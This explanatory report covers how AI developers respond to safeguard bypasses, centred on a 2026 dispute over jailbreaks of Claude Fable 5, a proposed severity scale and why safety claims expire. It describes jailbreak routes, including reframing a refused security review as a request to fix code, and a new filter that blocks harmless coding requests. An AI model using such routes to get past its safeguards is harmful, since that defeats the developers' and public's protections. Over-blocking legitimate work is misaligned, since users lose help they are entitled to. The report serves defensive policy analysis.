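Outsiders can learn a lot from prompts alone, as reporters showed in January 2026. Users of the social network X had been using its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. X announced that it had blocked Grok's account on the network from making such edits for all users. Reporters found that the separate Grok app could still produce sexualised images of real people. The announcement may have been accurate about the account, but it did not mean that Grok could no longer make such images.

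Reporters can run this kind of test with pictures of themselves or of adults who agree to it. They can't lawfully test whether a model will produce sexual images of children, because making such an image is a crime in Britain and many other countries, whatever the purpose. If a developer claimed that its model couldn't produce such images, a tester who tried to refute the claim would risk prosecution.

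In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let authorised testers, such as AI developers and child protection organisations, check whether models can produce child sexual abuse material. These testers could examine the weights of an open-weight model directly, but to test a closed model they would also need its developer to provide a version without filters.

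## Handling a reported bypass and keeping the claim current

When someone gets past a limit, the developer has to work out how serious the problem is, fix what it can and correct its claim. Anthropic had to do this in June 2026, days after it released Claude Fable 5. The US government disagreed with the company about how serious the problem was, and the public lost access to the model for almost three weeks.

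### From the launch to the suspension

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, it said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for the model, though the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. An outside partner had sent the model harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks. The model complied with none of them, even when the partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic added that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible. It aimed to make them so slow and costly that it could catch attackers before they used one widely.

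Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, posted screenshots that appeared to show Fable 5 giving out information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It said Pliny had got past the model's trained refusals but not the separate filters. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, still counted this as a bypass. Whether it was a bypass depends on whether "safeguards" includes refusals, so a developer should define the term when it writes the claim.

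A finding by researchers at Amazon had far greater consequences. Anthropic showed their paper to Katie Moussouris, a specialist in the disclosure of software flaws, who described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that test the fixes.

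Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the Treasury secretary. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026) reports that White House officials asked the National Security Agency to help review it, and that the agency said it believed people could remove Fable 5's guardrails. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off. In *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, Willison published the log of a script that called the model about once a minute and received its last reply just before 10 p.m.

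The government has published little about its reasons. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, Freifeld and Shepardson reported for Reuters in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 beforehand and had approved it. A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted by the privacy association IAPP.

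Anthropic then trained a new filter, which the company says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. The new filter also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure. A columnist for the law firm Steptoe, who had already had trouble getting Fable 5 to answer bland questions about drug patents, found it even more restrictive afterwards. On June 26 the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

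Before the return, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That is hard to reconcile with the order. In July, S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, had told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and had named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. CAISI may have tested the old safeguards only after the order, and strong filters can still fail in one place, but outsiders cannot tell whether either explains the discrepancy without seeing the assessment.

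### What the two sides disagreed about

Anthropic judged the bypass by what it added to an attacker's existing tools. The company tested weaker models on the flaws described in Amazon's report, and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found them. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. By this standard the suspension protected nobody, because an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. Kahn (2026) reported in *‘Fix this code’* that about 100 security professionals had signed an open letter making a similar argument.

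The government seems to have treated the bypass as a sign that other requests might also get past Fable 5's filters. This view is defensible because the filters were the main barrier between the public and a model that was unusually good at exploiting software, and rewording a request had been enough to get past them. A foreign intelligence service could also spend far more time looking for other bypasses than Amazon's researchers did.

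Anthropic's comparison doesn't fully answer that worry. The flaws in Amazon's report were already known or deliberately planted, and weaker models found them too, so they were fairly easy to spot. To show that the technique adds nothing, a tester would also have to try it on flaws that only Fable 5's underlying model can find. Anthropic doesn't mention such a trial in its account of its tests.

The exploit code is also awkward for Anthropic. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the order, described only the discovery of a few minor, known flaws. The exploit demonstration appeared in the company's June 30 account. Anthropic classed the whole finding as minor, even though its own list of restricted uses includes exploit development. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Amazon's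 concerns centred on this kind of code, known as a proof of concept, according to people familiar with them. Security teams use such code to understand a flaw and check that a repair works, but an attacker can build a working attack from it.

A bigger weakness in the government's position is that its standard would rule out almost any release. Every current model has narrow jailbreaks, and Anthropic argued that if one were enough to justify a suspension, developers would have to stop releasing frontier models. The NSA's reported view would be a much better reason for a suspension if the agency meant that the technique worked on many kinds of attack, but it has published no evidence of that. Steptoe's columnist quoted Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, as saying he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

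Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour, because a model has to find flaws in code before it can repair them. She was partly right, since Anthropic blocked the technique but also hindered people who had legitimate bugs to fix.

### A proposed scale for severity

In July, Anthropic published a draft of a scale it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to rate cyber jailbreaks. The scale resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

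| Axis | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output takes even experts well beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Someone who knows the technique needs little skill with AI models to turn it into an attack |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

The assessor adds up the scores and converts the total into one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If each were three times as serious, for example, a critical jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a low one.

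If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise if, for example, the developer has no quick repair or the jailbreak has revealed a dangerous new flaw in widely used software.

Anthropic illustrates the capability axis with Log4Shell, a serious flaw, made public in December 2021, in a common piece of logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have scored highly. The same jailbreak today would score zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw. The model's output would be the same in both cases, but it would now be compared with better tools.

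A moving comparison like this helps a developer decide which bypass to repair first. It is less suitable for a claim about risk, for which Anthropic elsewhere uses a fixed baseline of 2023 tools. Each capable model a developer releases can also shift the comparison and lower the next jailbreak's score. Two of the models that matched Fable 5 on Amazon's flaws, Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5, were Anthropic products.

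The scale also leaves the most important number to judgement. The assessor has to decide which tools count as widely available, how much help to give the weaker models in the comparison, and whether to test the technique on harder targets than the reporter did. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding, there was no capability gain, so the score would be CJS-0. An official who suspected that the technique would work on harder flaws would have given it a higher first score, and the two sides would have had much the same argument as they did in June. The rule against lowering a level does not protect against a first score that is too low.

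The companies drafting the scale have an interest in the scores. A low score lets a developer keep selling a model and fix it without hurry, while its competitors might prefer a high one. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that an independent body should own the scale, and favours the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The writer discloses being a founding member of that project. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, proposed its own rating system in November 2026. That system could give developers a common vocabulary, but it doesn't make the scoring independent of them.

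Resilient Cyber also draws a warning from CVSS. For years, until it changed its approach, the US government set repair deadlines by severity scores alone, which don't account for whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach the affected machine. A jailbreak score has the same gap, since the same technique matters much less in a customer service chatbot than in an agent with access to a company's live systems.

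A bypass with a low severity score can still make a claim false. If a developer says that its filter blocks exploit development and someone obtains an exploit, the claim is false even if a free tool could have written the same code. The developer should use the score to decide how fast to act, but should correct the claim whatever the score is.

### Why a claim expires

A claim can be accurate at release and become false later, even if the developer changes nothing. Commenting on Fable 5's launch in Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*, Sally Vincent, a threat researcher at the security company Exabeam, warned that claims of resistance to jailbreaks describe a single point in time.

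New attacks are the most obvious reason a claim goes out of date. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers for a few hundred dollars, using a method that human red-teamers had not tested. More attacks that earlier tests missed are likely. Resilient Cyber describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The proof doesn't establish how long an attacker would need to find a prompt that works, so a developer setting an expiry date has to estimate that from tests.

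Better tools can make an unchanged model more capable. Before the launch, Anthropic had Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 play the card game *Slay the Spire* with and without files for keeping notes. The notes improved Fable 5's results three times as much as Opus 4.8's. Keeping track of a long task helps a model in both a card game and a cyberattack, though the two are otherwise very different. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a test with poor tools will underestimate the strongest models most.

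Later fine-tuning can also invalidate a claim that a model cannot do something. In May 2026, researchers reported weakening the refusals of two older GPT models by fine-tuning them through OpenAI's own training service.

If someone steals a model's weights, every claim that rests on filters or account checks immediately fails for the stolen copy, and the developer may not know. Anthropic takes the risk of theft by well-resourced states seriously. Competitors can also copy part of a model's ability without its weights by training their own model on its answers. Anthropic says it has caught large-scale attempts to do this to Claude. Such a copy would not have Claude's filters.

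The last cause is a new version under an old name. Between June and August 2026, "Claude Fable 5" referred to at least four versions of the service. Anthropic changed the hidden limit on AI research within two days of the launch, added the new cyber filter on July 1 and rewrote the biology filter in August. By then it was also sending blocked biology requests to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. A test of "Fable 5" from mid-June is therefore weak evidence of how the service handled a biology question in September, and a customer who knew only the model's name couldn't tell that anything had changed.

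### How fast developers can repair each limit

The quickest response is to switch the model off, which took Anthropic less than five hours on June 12. Repairing a filter takes longer but doesn't require changing the model. Anthropic hasn't said how long it spent on the filter against Amazon's technique, but that work, the government's tests and the negotiations together took 18 days. Refining a filter so that it blocks fewer honest users can take months, as it did with biology. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using against power grids or banks, Anthropic now promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

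| Where the limit sits | What a repair involves | Who keeps the faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Retraining a small separate model or changing its threshold | Nobody, once the developer has updated every service |
| Refusals in a closed model | Further training, then new tests of the whole model | Customers on older or fine-tuned versions |
| Data filtering in a closed model | Unlearning as a stopgap, or a new pretraining run | Customers on older or fine-tuned versions |
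| Anything in published weights | A corrected release, which users are free to ignore | Everyone who kept a copy |

Refusals take longer to repair than filters because retraining changes the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned. The developer has to check that the new version hasn't become worse at ordinary work or started refusing harmless questions. If the model is closed, the developer can put a filter in front of the old version in the meantime.

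A developer cannot update copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, or add a filter to them, so a claim about such a model needs a much larger safety margin at release.

### How long a limit can keep a capability scarce

Even if a closed model's limits hold, they keep a capability out of general reach only until someone publishes another model that has it, which doesn't take long. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

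Fable 5 launched on June 9, so the cybersecurity estimate implies that an open-weight model with similar skills would appear between early December 2026 and early January 2027. This range is rough because a lag averaged over many tests may not hold for a particular skill, such as writing exploits for a browser, and benchmark scores may overstate the skills of models whose developers trained them with those benchmarks in mind.

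The adaptation buffer that the UK AI Security Institute describes is a six-month lead, and defenders lost part of it to the suspension. Security teams in the United States went without Mythos 5 for two weeks, about 8 percent of that lead, and teams abroad waited longer. After Fable 5's return, Moussouris wrote that the cut-off had inconvenienced Chinese developers, who train partly on the outputs of American models, but had not slowed them down.

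Because of the lag, a developer's claim that "our safeguards keep this capability from the public" may be fair in June and wrong by January, even if nobody has beaten the safeguards.

### A maintenance schedule

A developer can deal with most of this by deciding in advance which events will make it repeat its tests.

| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| Someone reports a bypass | Reproduce it, try it on harder tasks than the reporter did, and search stored traffic for earlier uses |
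| A new kind of attack works on another company's model | Try it on the developer's own |
| New agent software improves scores on long tasks | Repeat the capability tests with that software |
| The developer starts selling fine-tuning | Test refusals and unlearning again on fine-tuned copies |
| The filter, the substitute model or the weights change | Repeat the tests behind the claim and give the service a new version number |
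| Someone steals or leaks the weights | Withdraw every claim that depends on filters or account checks |
| An open-weight model reaches the same level | Withdraw any claim that the safeguards keep the capability scarce |

The developer will miss some changes, so the claim needs an expiry date as well. For a cybersecurity claim that compares the model with other available tools, six months is a sensible maximum, since open-weight models will have roughly caught up by then. A claim about a filter should expire sooner, perhaps after three months, because skilled testers have found universal jailbreaks within hours. The developer should then repeat the tests with current attacks and tools, because rerunning the old test set would show only that the old attacks still fail.

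How long a developer keeps its records also limits how long it has to check whether anyone used a bypass. Anthropic keeps traffic on its most capable models for 30 days and then deletes it in almost all cases, so if it learns of a new technique in March, it can't find out whether anyone used that technique in January. A developer with the same rule should search its records for newly discovered techniques at least once a month.

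When a claim fails, the developer should publish a correction next to the original wording. Anthropic's post of June 30 did much of this for Fable 5. It described the bypass, the repair and the side effect on honest users, but it didn't say how many more harmless requests the new filter would block. A fuller correction, for the invented Model X, might run:

> On 4 January 2027 we said that our filters would stop technical non-experts from obtaining a working exploit through our app. On 20 February a tester with that level of skill obtained one, so the claim was false. We changed the filter on 1 March. It now wrongly blocks 2 percent of ordinary coding requests, up from 1 percent. Our records go back to 21 January and show nobody else using the technique.

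The dates show that the records don't cover the first 17 days after release. The developer doesn't know whether anyone used the technique in that time and should say so in the correction.
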